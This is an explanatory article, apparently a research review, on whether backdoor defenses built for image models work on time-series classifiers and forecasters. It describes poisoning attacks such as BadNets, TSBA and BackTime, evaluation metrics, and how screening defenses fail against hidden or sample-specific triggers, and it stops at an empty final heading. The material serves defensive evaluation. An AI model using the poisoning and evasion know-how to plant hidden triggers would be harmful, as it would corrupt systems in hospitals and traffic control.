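# Do backdoor defenses built for image models work on time-series models?

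## Backdoors, time-series models and the image defenses under test

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so its owner can test it on ordinary data and deploy it without noticing anything wrong. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means altering a small share of the examples so that the model learns to link the trigger to a wrong answer.

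Backdoor research began with images. BadNets, the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, stamped a small checkerboard onto some training images and changed their labels. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, report that poisoning 10% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was enough for the model to give the attacker's label to 99% of the test images that carried the checkerboard. Researchers then developed many defenses for image models. But many models in hospitals, power grids and traffic centres read time series, meaning measurements in order of time, and image defenses may not work on them. The evidence on this is recent and limited. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, still called the matter unclear for models that classify time series. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in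 *TIMEGUARD*, published what they describe as the first systematic evaluation for models that forecast time series.

### A heartbeat with the wrong label

A time-series classifier assigns one label to a whole series. The series is a table of numbers with $T$ time steps and $C$ channels, where each channel holds one variable, such as the readings from one sensor or electrode.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 1,000 recorded heartbeats, each with a cardiologist's label. An attacker who can reach the collection picks 100 of them, adds a faint wave to each, no taller than a tenth of the beat's own height, and changes the label to "normal". The hospital then trains as usual, which amounts to minimising the sum of two errors:

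$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}[\ell(f(x),y)] + \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_p}[\ell(f(x'),y')]$$

Here $D_c$ is the untouched data, $D_p$ the altered data, $f$ the classifier, $\ell$ the error on one example and $y'$ the attacker's label. Ordinary training treats both terms alike, so the model learns to diagnose clean heartbeats and also to classify any heartbeat containing the wave as "normal". When the attacker later adds the wave to an arrhythmic beat, the classifier labels it "normal" too.

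The hospital is invented, but the proportions come from the 2022 experiments of Jiang and colleagues, who altered 10% of the training examples (the poisoning rate) and limited the trigger to 10% of the signal's range. On ECG5000, a public dataset of heartbeats, their attack made a convolutional classifier give the attacker's label to 89.0% of triggered beats (the attack success rate). When the attacker also ran the training, the success rate rose to 100%, while accuracy on clean beats fell only from 94.6% to 92.7%.

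### A traffic forecast that bends on command

A forecaster instead maps a stretch of the past to a stretch of the future, usually for all channels at once. Each training example is a window containing the history $X[t-L_{\text{in}}:t]$ and the future $X[t:t+L_{\text{out}}]$, where the end index is exclusive. Developers create examples by sliding this window along one long record, a step at a time, so neighbouring examples share nearly all of their data. PEMS03, a traffic dataset from California, holds readings from 358 road sensors at five-minute intervals. With 12 steps on each side, the forecaster uses one hour of traffic to predict the next. Each reading, except those near the ends of the record, appears in 24 windows, 12 times as history and 12 times as part of the correct answer.

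There is no separate label for an attacker to change. The right answer is itself a piece of the record, so the attacker writes both the trigger and the false answer into the series, one after the other. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, introduced this scheme, which Nguyen and colleagues write as

$$X[t-L_{\text{tgr}}:t,\,S] \leftarrow G_t, \qquad X[t:t+L_{\text{ptn}},\,S] \leftarrow X[t-L_{\text{tgr}}-1,\,S] \oplus P$$

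At a chosen moment $t$, on a chosen set of channels $S$, the trigger $G_t$ overwrites the last $L_{\text{tgr}}$ steps of history. The next $L_{\text{ptn}}$ steps become the last genuine reading before the trigger plus a fixed template $P$, for instance a cone that rises and falls. (The symbol $\oplus$ means that the same starting value is added at every step of the template.)

Cities already use traffic forecasts to time their lights; Lin and colleagues cite Google's Project Green Light. An attacker who has poisoned such a system's training data, and who can later falsify a few minutes of readings from some sensors, can make the model predict a false surge in traffic on those roads. The lights then adjust to it. Unlike an attacker who has a complete recording of a heartbeat, this one must choose each false reading in advance, without knowing the true reading, because the system uses the data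 live.

Overlapping windows make the poisoned data messy in a way that image datasets are not. With a four-step trigger, a six-step target pattern and the 12-step windows above, one injection changes ten steps, and 33 training windows include at least one of them. Only one window has the whole trigger in its history and the whole pattern in its future. Eight more have the whole trigger in their history, but part or all of the pattern is there too. The other 24 have only part of the trigger in their history, or none of it.

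It is harder to define a poisoned window than a poisoned image. The attacker either altered an image or did not, but a window may contain only part of the trigger or target pattern. Lin and colleagues count a window as poisoned only if its history contains the complete trigger, and they weight it by how much of the target pattern remains in its future. This rule is sensible for an attacker optimising a trigger, but it is less useful to a defender deciding which windows to discard, who knows neither the trigger nor the target pattern.

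### Who controls what

In the weakest threat model, the attacker can only tamper with the data, which the victim then collects and unknowingly trains on. BackTime uses this threat model, as does one of the two settings in the 2022 experiments on classifiers. In the other setting, the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, also assume a provider with full control of training. In *BadTime*, an attack on long-range forecasters by Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), the victim uploads data and a model design to a malicious training platform, which may change the training procedure but not the design.

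Someone who downloads a finished model cannot screen its training data or protect its training run. Nguyen and colleagues consider full control of the training pipeline less realistic, so their main comparison uses an attacker who only poisons data. Their defender does not know the trigger, the target pattern, or which time steps and channels were poisoned. The defender in the 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues does not even know whether an attack took place.

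Five attacks recur in tests of defenses on time series:

- The fixed noise segment is BadNets carried over to series. Huang and colleagues replace a set stretch of each poisoned series with Gaussian noise and keep the pattern constant from sample to sample. In the forecasting version, which Nguyen and colleagues call Random, one random trigger serves for every injection and touches 30% of the channels.
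- TimeTrojan (2022) attacks classifiers. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the attack looks for the time steps that matter most to the target class, puts the trigger there and tunes it with an evolutionary search.
- TSBA, the attack from the 2022 experiments above (its conference version dates from 2023), trains a second network to generate triggers for a classifier. Each sample gets its own trigger, as large as the sample itself, so it can touch every time step and every channel.
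- FreqBack (2025) shapes its trigger to the frequencies to which the victim model reacts most. The version that Nguyen and colleagues adapted to forecasting learns a single trigger for all samples and writes it into a subset of channels.
- BackTime (2024) attacks forecasters. A generator network that models the correlations between channels produces a different trigger for each injection, and only the chosen channels carry it.

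### What each family of defenses takes for granted

A defender can act before, during or after training, or once the model is in use. The table groups the image-derived defenses by what they do. It is based on the comparison of 13 methods by Nguyen and colleagues and the shorter accounts in the two papers by Jiang and colleagues. Each row covers a varied family of defenses but gives only the assumption that its best-known members share.

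| Family | Examples | Needs access to | Rests on the assumption that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, TED | The training data and the internal features of a model trained on it; for TED also a clean subset | Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal features |
| Trigger inversion | Neural Cleanse | The trained model and some clean inputs | One pattern turns any input into the attacker's class, and it is abnormally small next to what other classes need |
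| Run-time input tests | STRIP, TeCo | The model's outputs over many passes per input; for STRIP also a clean subset | Predictions on triggered inputs respond differently to disturbance than predictions on clean inputs |
| Repair | Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, neural attention distillation (NAD) | The model's weights and a clean subset | The backdoor is separable from the model's ordinary skill, so clean data can expose or overwrite it |
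| Robust training | Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), E2ABL | The training data and control of the training run | The model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones |

Of the 13 methods, all but spectral signatures, ABL and TeCo need a clean subset, a small set of extra data that the defender knows to be unpoisoned. This requirement may be hard to meet for time series. Anyone can look through a few hundred photographs and notice a sticker or a wrong label, but tampering is harder to see in a few hundred stretches of transformer temperature. Lin and colleagues argue that people need specialist knowledge to spot tampering in a series, so they measure the stealth of their own attack with anomaly detectors instead of human judges.

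Some of these assumptions were already doubtful for images. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that many classical screening and inversion tools work against a reusable patch but are less effective when the trigger differs from sample to sample. If Neural Cleanse fails against TSBA, the cause could therefore be the time-series data or the sample-specific trigger, which also causes problems on images. Attributing the failure to the data would require a comparison in which the image and time-series attacks use the same kind of trigger.

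### How a series differs from a picture

It is reasonable to expect image defenses to transfer to time-series models, at least to classifiers. Jiang and colleagues chose images and time series for their joint 2024 study partly because both consist of continuous values, unlike text, and they used the same network design, ResNet-34, for both. A defense that inspects filters (the convolutional units inside such a network) or monitors the training loss can run on a heartbeat classifier with few changes. However, several properties of time series give reason to doubt that the defense's underlying assumption still holds.

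The most obvious difference between images and time series is order in time. A run-time test disturbs an input and checks how the prediction changes. A photograph tends to survive moderate blurring or blending because its content is spread over two dimensions and much of it is redundant. But blending two heartbeats whose peaks don't line up may produce a signal that resembles neither. Forecasting models are even more sensitive to changes in the steps just before the forecast begins, which affect the output most and are also where BackTime puts its trigger. If a disturbance changes predictions on clean inputs as much as on triggered ones, the test can't distinguish the two.

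Neighbouring steps also depend on each other, and so do channels. In forecasting, the overlap described above spreads poisoned steps across dozens of windows in varying amounts, so there may be no clear boundary between clean and poisoned windows for a defense to find. When an attacker poisons 30% of the sensors in PEMS03, about 107 of them, the other 251 still carry genuine readings, so a score for the whole window mostly reflects clean data. Nguyen and colleagues call this channel-level signal dilution. It would hurt screening most directly, and also any inversion that searches all channels at once.

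Trigger inversion was designed around small, compact triggers, such as a sticker on a stop sign. Time series have no natural equivalent. When Jiang and colleagues attacked classifiers with a fixed burst of extreme values at the start of the series, the attack succeeded on 42.5% to 62.4% of triggered inputs across 13 datasets and three architectures. Low-amplitude noise along the entire series succeeded on 64.3% to 80.6%. They argue that a series has fewer dimensions in which to hide a trigger, and that genuine peaks mask sudden jumps, so effective triggers change the signal smoothly from end to end. A defense that searches for an abnormally small pattern could therefore be looking for the wrong kind of trigger. This argument applies less to forecasting models, because the usual attacks on them do write a short segment into the series.

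Many time-series classifiers also have few classes; a typical pair is "arrhythmic" and "normal". Neural Cleanse computes one candidate trigger per class and looks for an outlier in trigger size. An outlier is easy to see among dozens of classes, but with only two, one trigger will be smaller than the other even in a clean model. Unlike the overlap of windows, this problem should affect only datasets with few classes.

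Forecasting models predict continuous values instead of classes, so a defender has no labels to try one by one and no label groups to search for outliers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore excluded methods that depend on a discrete set of outputs from their comparison. Internal features may be a poor substitute for labels because they vary with the model's design. Some forecasters split a series into trend and season, others convert it to frequencies, and others handle each channel separately, so a rule tuned to one design's features may be of little use for another.

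The training loss may also stop being informative. ABL relies on poisoned images being unusually easy to learn. In a regression task, the loss on clean windows may fall just as fast, and half-poisoned windows blur whatever gap remains, an effect that Nguyen and colleagues call training-loss degeneration. Abbasi and colleagues note that even within vision, defenses for whole-image classification do not automatically carry over to models that locate objects or label every pixel, although only the form of the output has changed. Forecasting changes both the input and the output, so a defense that works on heartbeat classification has been tested only on the change of input.

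## Setting up a fair test of a defense

Ruining a model also disables its backdoor, so a test of a defense needs to measure at least whether the trigger still works and whether the model still does its job on ordinary data. Classifiers and forecasters need different metrics for these.

### Scores for classifiers

For a classifier $f$, a trigger $p$ and the attacker's label $y'$, the attack success rate and clean accuracy are

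$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\mathbf{1}[f(x\odot p)=y'],\qquad \text{CA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Here $D$ is the clean test set, $D_t$ contains the test inputs that receive the trigger, $\odot$ means adding the trigger or writing it over part of the series, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true.

$D_t$ should exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's class. If the attacker's label is "normal" and half the test heartbeats really are normal, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 50%. Even without those inputs, a model with no backdoor would have an ASR above zero, because the trigger distorts the signal and causes some ordinary mistakes. The ASR should therefore be compared with that of a model trained on clean data and tested on the same triggered inputs.

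CA should also be compared with a reference, and the one that matters to the model's owner is the CA of a model that nobody attacked. In their 2024 study, Jiang and colleagues report that one version of TimeTrojan cut CA on ArabicDigits, a set of spoken digits, from 86.24% to 69.12%. After anti-backdoor learning (ABL), CA was 81.83%, almost 13 points higher than the backdoored model's but more than four points lower than the unattacked model's.

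Run-time tests flag suspicious inputs without changing the model, so they should be evaluated with detection metrics such as AUROC and F1. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value far below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups but clean inputs tend to get the higher scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that contain a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that the test flags). If half the inputs contain a trigger, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.6 on such a set is worse than flagging every input.

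### Scores for forecasters

A forecaster has no labels to count, so Nguyen and colleagues measure distances:

$$\text{MAE}_C=\text{mean}\,|f(X_h)-X_f|,\qquad \text{MAE}_P=\text{mean}\,|f(\tilde X_h)-\tilde X_f|$$

$X_h$ is a clean history and $X_f$ is its true future. $\tilde X_h$ is a history with the trigger in it, and $\tilde X_f$ is the future the attacker wants the model to predict. A defender wants a low MAE_C and a high MAE_P.

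A high MAE_P can mislead, though. Take TED++, a screening method that follows each example through the layers of a network. On the Weather dataset, with the forecaster TimesNet and the fixed random trigger, it raised MAE_P from 12.684 to 32.157. That looks like a success until one sees that MAE_C rose from 16.653 to 30.764. The model missed the attacker's target by more largely because it missed everything by more. Nguyen and colleagues call such cases "false wins" and built the Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating to catch them:

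$$\text{FDER}=\frac{\max(0,\rho_P)-\max(0,\rho_C)+1}{2},\qquad \rho_P=1-\frac{\text{MAE}_P^{\text{und}}}{\text{MAE}_P},\quad \rho_C=1-\frac{\text{MAE}_C^{\text{und}}}{\text{MAE}_C}$$

The superscript "und" marks the undefended model. Each $\rho$ is 0 if the error stays the same, 0.5 if it doubles, and approaches 1 as it grows further. A defense scores 0.5 if it leaves both errors unchanged or multiplies them by the same factor. It scores 0.75 if it doubles MAE_P and leaves the error on clean forecasts unchanged.

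Fine-pruning makes a good worked example. It removes filters that clean inputs rarely activate, then briefly retrains the model on clean data. On PEMS03 under the Random attack, averaged over three forecasters, it raised MAE_P from 17.772 to 31.643 and MAE_C from 17.634 to 19.020:

$$\rho_P=1-\frac{17.772}{31.643}=0.438,\qquad \rho_C=1-\frac{17.634}{19.020}=0.073,\qquad \text{FDER}=\frac{0.438-0.073+1}{2}=0.683$$

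The published figure is 0.633. The results for the individual forecasters account for the gap:

| Forecaster | MAE_P, before → after | MAE_C, before → after | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 14.959 → 49.054 | 16.286 → 16.836 | 0.831 |
| SimpleTM | 19.007 → 25.735 | 17.510 → 17.396 | 0.631 |
| TimesNet | 19.351 → 20.139 | 19.104 → 22.828 | 0.438 |

The mean of the three scores is 0.633. Averaging the errors before computing the score gives 0.683, because FEDformer's large rise in MAE_P then has more weight. A reader can't see from either average that fine-pruning worked well on one forecaster and, judging by the score, did slight harm on another.

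### Where FDER goes wrong

FDER sets no minimum accuracy for clean forecasts. The TED++ result above scores 0.573, which is better than using no defense, even though the clean error nearly doubled, too much for anyone to deploy the forecaster.

The two $\max(0,\cdot)$ terms can also hide harm done by a defense. If a defense makes the attack more accurate, $\rho_P$ is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. This happened when ESTI, which splits the training data by loss, was used against the forecasting version of FreqBack on FEDformer and the Weather data. MAE_P fell from 9.423 to 5.191, so triggered forecasts were 45% closer to the attacker's target. The FDER was still 0.500, the same as for a defense that does nothing.

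The deeper trouble is with MAE_P itself, which measures distance from the attacker's target and not from the truth. Let $D$ be the average distance between the true future and the attacker's target, and let $E$ be the average error of the triggered forecast against the true future. The triangle inequality gives

$$|\text{MAE}_P-D|\le E$$

A perfect forecast has an MAE_P of exactly $D$. An MAE_P far above $D$ means the forecast is badly wrong, yet FDER keeps rising as MAE_P increases.

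Results for TimeGuard, the defense that Nguyen and colleagues propose, suggest that this can happen in practice. Under the Random attack on PEMS03, TimeGuard has an MAE_P of 173.7 with SimpleTM and 39.9 with TimesNet. If both forecasters faced the same test windows and targets, $D$ is the same for both, and their errors $E$ must add up to at least 173.7 − 39.9 = 133.8. In that case, at least one of them missed the true future by an average of 66.9 or more on triggered inputs, compared with clean errors of 17.5 and 19.7. SimpleTM has the higher FDER (0.945 against 0.743), but it may well have the worse triggered forecasts.

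A defended model can make large errors here even if the backdoor is gone, because the trigger overwrites the most recent readings with noise, which would cause errors in a clean model too. A fair test therefore feeds the same triggered windows to a forecaster trained on clean data and reports both its MAE_P and its error against the true future. A defended model that matches the clean forecaster on both has lost the backdoor, and raising MAE_P further gains nothing. Nguyen and colleagues plot some forecasts in which TimeGuard partly recovers the real trend, which is encouraging, but a few plots can't replace an average.

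### Which undefended model?

Every FDER compares a defended model with an undefended one, so its value depends on which undefended model is used. For BackTime on PEMS03, Nguyen and colleagues report undefended results twice, in the main comparison and as the "no shift" case of an experiment on drifting data. The two sets differ. TimesNet has an MAE_C of 19.459 and an MAE_P of 22.713 in the main comparison, but 22.041 and 21.293 in the "no shift" case.

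IMS is a repair method that learns which parts of a network to mask. In the main comparison, its results on TimesNet are 22.049 and 21.278, almost identical to those of the second undefended model. Its results on FEDformer and SimpleTM also match, with all six numbers within 0.015 of the undefended values. Most likely, IMS barely changed a second set of backdoored models, and its score was then calculated by comparing them with the first set. If so, its FDERs of 0.586 on FEDformer and 0.441 on TimesNet measure the difference between two training runs.

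Other repair methods may have started from the second set too. Scored against that set, fine-pruning on TimesNet under BackTime would get 0.547 instead of the published 0.460, so it would appear to help slightly instead of doing slight harm. This difference of 0.09 is larger than many of the gaps between defenses in that comparison, and the main tables don't show the spread over repeated runs, which would help readers judge it.

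### One attack, two reputations

TSBA, the attack that generates a separate trigger for every sample, reached an ASR of 94.13% on the hand-gesture dataset UWave in the 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues found that its average ASR was below 50% on UWave and every other dataset they tried except Eye. A defense that brings ASR down to 15% has removed a working backdoor if ASR started at 94%, but a backdoor that started below 50% was already failing more often than not.

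The choice of model probably explains part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues used only ResNet-34, a convolutional network. Huang and colleagues tested five architectures, including recurrent networks, which read a series step by step. They also measured how much each model's loss rose when they disturbed inputs at one frequency at a time. Recurrent networks were most sensitive to low frequencies, while convolutional and self-attention models were more sensitive to middle and high ones. On the recurrent network they examined, TSBA's triggers were mostly at middle and high frequencies, so such triggers should work better on ResNet-34.

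The target label also differed. All poisoned samples in the Jiang study shared one label, while the preliminary tests by Huang and colleagues used "a random target label". The model had a much harder association to learn if that label changed from sample to sample, but the choice should matter little if they drew one label at random and kept it. The poisoning rate is a less obvious cause. Jiang and colleagues altered 10% of the training data, while Huang and colleagues write the attacker's objective with a triggered copy of every training sample, which taken literally is a higher rate. The two groups also had different interests in TSBA, since Jiang and colleagues invented it and Huang and colleagues were proposing a replacement. Separating these possible causes would take runs that change one factor at a time.

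A weak attack can make a repair method look better than it is, because a bit of ordinary retraining might have removed the backdoor too. But the same attack can make ABL look worse, since ABL finds poisoned examples by how fast the model learns them and, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a model learns a potent trigger faster. A fair test therefore uses attacks of several strengths.

A similar problem arises in forecasting, where a low FDER can mean that either the defense or the attack is ineffective. If the undefended model already misses the attacker's target by a wide margin, even a perfect defense can't raise MAE_P much. When Nguyen and colleagues lengthened the forecast from 12 steps to 48, BackTime's undefended MAE_P rose above 30 on all three forecasters, and TimeGuard's FDER fell accordingly.

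### What the percentages amount to

Public time-series datasets are often far smaller than CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images. At a 10% poisoning rate, an attacker alters 5,000 of those images, and ABL, a defense that makes the model unlearn the most suspicious 1% of its training data, isolates 500. In a training set of 500 series, the same rates give 50 altered series and five isolated ones. If one of those five is a clean series picked by mistake, it makes up a fifth of what the model unlearns.

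On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues saw a noticeable rise in ASR when fewer than five poisoned images ended up in the part of the data treated as clean. Researchers using a small dataset should report counts as well as percentages, and repeat the experiment with several random choices of poisoned series.

Two studies that name the same dataset may also have used different data. Without an attack, a classifier scored 94.6% on ECG5000 in the 2022 experiments on TSBA but 99.6% in the 2024 study. Different networks or different splits into training and test data could explain the gap.

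In forecasting, even the poisoning rate is open to interpretation. PEMS03 has 26,208 time steps, and Nguyen and colleagues train on 60% of them, about 15,700. Their default attack has a temporal poisoning rate of 3%. By their definition, this seems to count the moments at which the attacker injects a trigger, which makes about 470 injections. If each injection touches 33 windows, as in the earlier example, evenly spaced injections would reach nearly every training window, and randomly placed ones would reach about 63%. If the rate counted altered steps instead, there would be 47 injections, touching about 10% of the windows. A screening method that discards whole windows would be workable if 10% were affected, but not if 63% or more were.

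### A narrow default for forecasting

The main forecasting comparison uses three datasets and three forecasters, each predicting 12 time steps from the previous 12. The attacker poisons 3% of time steps and 30% of channels, and the target pattern is a cone. Thirty percent of channels is 107 sensors in PEMS03, but only about six of the 21 channels in Weather and two of the seven in ETTm1, a record of transformer temperature and load.

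Twelve steps also cover one hour of traffic in PEMS03 but three hours in ETTm1. The length is unclear for Weather. Nguyen and colleagues describe hourly observations from 2010 to 2013, which would make about 35,000 steps, but the dataset has 52,696. That number would fit one year of readings taken every ten minutes.

Their appendix varies much of this, but seldom for the image-derived defenses. Of those, PDB appears most often. It trains the model to respond to the defender's own harmless trigger.

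| What changes | Values | Defenses tested |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast length | 24, 36 and 48 steps | TimeGuard |
| Poisoning rates | Up to 4% of time steps and 40% of channels | TimeGuard |
| Share of channels, extreme case | 100% | TimeGuard, PDB |
| Target pattern | Up-and-down, rising trend | TimeGuard, PDB, fine-tuning, fine-pruning |
| Attack | BadTime | TimeGuard, PDB |
| Forecaster | Four further designs, one built on language models | TimeGuard; PDB only on the largest language model |
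| Dataset | Traffic with 2,352 channels, bike rentals, exchange rates | TimeGuard, PDB |
| Drift at test time | Changes in scale, mean and trend | TimeGuard, PDB |

All 13 image-derived defenses also faced a fourth attack, Manhattan, whose triggers come from real segments of the data. But for most of them, the evidence of failure comes from 12-step windows at one pair of poisoning rates. The experiments don't show whether longer windows would make these defenses less effective or help them by providing more clean context.

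### What the defender may know

Many defenses have settings to tune, and the tuning can use information that no real defender would have. For spectral signatures, a method that looks for outliers in a model's internal features, Nguyen and colleagues tried three settings and kept the best-performing one. A real defender couldn't use MAE_P to choose a setting, because computing it requires the trigger. They also gave PDB the length of the attacker's trigger, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that PDB does substantially worse without it.

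These choices favour the image-derived defenses, which makes their failures more convincing and PDB's partial success less so. TimeGuard's designers also searched over a few values for two of its settings, so it deserves the same scrutiny.

A real defender usually doesn't know whether an attack took place, so a fair test should also run the defense on clean data to measure how much it harms the model's performance when there is no attack. On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, PDB raised the forecasting error by 8% and TimeGuard raised it by about 2%. Jiang and colleagues found that, with no attack present, fine-pruning lowered a classifier's accuracy on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, from 97.91% to 90.48%.

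### Why a test on time series needs an image control

When a defense fails on a heartbeat classifier, only a parallel test on an image model can show whether the time-series data caused the failure. Nguyen and colleagues tested no image models, so the closest thing to such a control is the 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, which used the same network and poisoning rate for both kinds of data.

Its fairest comparison is between two attacks whose triggers differ from sample to sample, Dynamic for images and TSBA for time series. Neural attention distillation (NAD) repairs a model by fine-tuning a copy of it on clean data, then retraining the original to imitate the copy. Each cell gives ASR, then CA, in percent.

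| Dataset | No defense | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 100.0 / 86.4 | 87.6 / 82.5 | 31.6 / 73.1 |
| GTSRB (images) | 100.0 / 97.1 | 99.8 / 85.2 | 69.6 / 79.2 |
| ArabicDigits (series) | 97.7 / 83.5 | 63.2 / 62.2 | 57.6 / 71.3 |
| ECG5000 (series) | 98.7 / 98.1 | 58.7 / 63.5 | 45.2 / 74.6 |
| UWave (series) | 94.1 / 89.7 | 54.7 / 73.7 | 48.5 / 77.1 |

Fine-pruning barely weakened the backdoor in the image models, so its poor results on time series can't count as a failure to transfer. Judged by attack success rate alone, it even did better on time series. But it lowered clean accuracy by almost 35 points on ECG5000, compared with four on CIFAR-10, so the better attack success rate looks like a result of damage to the classifier rather than removal of the backdoor.

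NAD left an ASR of 45% to 58% on the time series, between its two image results, so that comparison gives no reason to think time series are harder for it. Against BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, NAD cut ASR on the same image datasets to 3.48% and 0.22%. The gap between those figures and the TSBA results is more plausibly due to the trigger than to the use of time series.

The control isn't perfect, since Dynamic and TSBA are different attacks and the datasets differ in size and difficulty. Forecasters need an extra step because they differ from image classifiers in both input and output. A defense would have to run on an image classifier, a time-series classifier, and then a forecaster, with triggers as similar as possible. If it works on the first two and fails on the third, the cause is more likely to be the form of the output than the form of the input.

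### A checklist for published results

- **References.** Do the results include the exact model that the defense started from, and a model trained on clean data and given the same triggered inputs?
- **Attack strength.** Did the backdoor work well before the defense, without a drop in clean accuracy that the owner would have noticed?
- **Correctness.** For a forecaster, how far are triggered forecasts from the true future, and not only from the attacker's target?
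- **Separate results.** Are there figures for each model and dataset, with the spread over repeated runs?
- **Counts.** How many series or windows did the attacker alter, and how many did the defense isolate or discard?
- **Defender's knowledge.** Could someone who has never seen the trigger have chosen the same settings and obtained the same clean subset?
- **No attack.** What does the defense cost on clean data?
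- **Informed attacker.** Did the researchers also try an attack designed to evade this particular defense?
- **Image control.** Does the same implementation work on an image model with a comparable trigger?

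## Screening training data with spectral signatures and activation clustering

A defender who holds the training data can try to find the poisoned examples and discard them. The two best-known screening methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, train a trial model on all the data, including the poison, and compare its internal features for examples that share a label. For example, a poisoned image might show a stop sign with a sticker, labeled "speed limit". The trial model gives this image the same label as genuine speed-limit signs, but it reacts to the sticker rather than the sign, and that difference should show up in its hidden layers.

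### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, record a vector of $d$ hidden features, $R(x_i)$, for each of its $n$ examples. A late layer works best.
3. Subtract the class mean $\bar R$ from each vector and stack the results into an $n\times d$ matrix.
4. Compute the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction along which the class varies most.
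5. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\left((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\right)^2$.
6. Remove the highest scorers from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The reason this can work is visible in the covariance of a class in which a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned:

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

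$\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariances of the clean and poisoned examples, and $\Delta$ is the difference between their means. The last term adds spread along the line that joins the two means. If this spread exceeds the ordinary variation, $v$ points roughly along that line. The poisoned examples then get the high scores, because the class mean lies close to the clean majority. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the mean of the poisoned group is nine times as far from the class mean as the mean of the clean group, so its squared distance is 81 times as large.

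Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poisoned from clean examples almost completely if $\|\Delta\|^2\ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups' means, $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of examples that are poisoned, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This guarantee requires the means to be farther apart when poison is rarer, about 7.7$\sigma$ at 10% poison and 14$\sigma$ at 3%.

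"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to a class of 5,000 clean ones. In most runs, few or no poisoned images remained after screening. The hardest case was a single grey pixel on pictures of planes labelled "bird". Of 250 poisoned images, 57 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because natural variation between pictures hid the mark.

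### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use the same raw material differently:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example.
3. Group the examples by label.
4. Compress the activations in each group to 10 numbers per example with independent component analysis, which finds a few statistically independent signals behind many correlated ones.
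5. Split each group in two with k-means, which assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

K-means also splits clean classes in two, so the last step must determine whether either cluster is poisoned. The simplest rule uses cluster size. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a class with 15% poison usually split 15 to 85, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70. A defender who expects at most 15% poison can therefore treat any cluster with less than 15% of its class as suspicious.

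Another rule measures how well the two clusters separate. Let $a$ be an example's mean distance to the others in its own cluster and $b$ its mean distance to those in the other cluster. Its silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The average score was at most 0.11 for every clean class and at least 0.13 for eight of the ten poisoned classes. The other two poisoned classes averaged 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separated all the poisoned classes from the clean ones.

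Chen and colleagues had the most success with a slower method, which is to retrain the model without the suspicious cluster and use the new model to classify the removed examples. If it assigns more of them to one other class than to their given label, the cluster is probably poisoned. This also reveals which class the attacker took the examples from.

On MNIST with 10% poison, the clustering step correctly classified 99.97% of examples as clean or poisoned, compared with 58.6% when it used raw pixels. It made no mistakes on a set of traffic signs or on film reviews poisoned by adding a word at the end. The reviews had only two labels, positive and negative, so having two classes doesn't by itself prevent the method from working, because it never compares one class with another.

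### Images already expose the weak point

These methods work only if the trial model's activations differ between poisoned and clean examples, and an attacker can try to reduce that difference. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that look natural, carry correct labels and don't show the trigger. The researchers tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with a threshold that flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poisoned images, even though the search was limited to the class known to contain them. In the best case it found almost half.

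Simpler attacks can also be hard to detect. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean features do not separate well on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. The grey-pixel case above is only partly consistent with this, because spectral signatures missed 57 poisoned images but removed enough to disable the backdoor. Screening can therefore disable a backdoor without finding every poisoned sample, at least when the attack is weak.

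### What to expect on heartbeats and other labelled series

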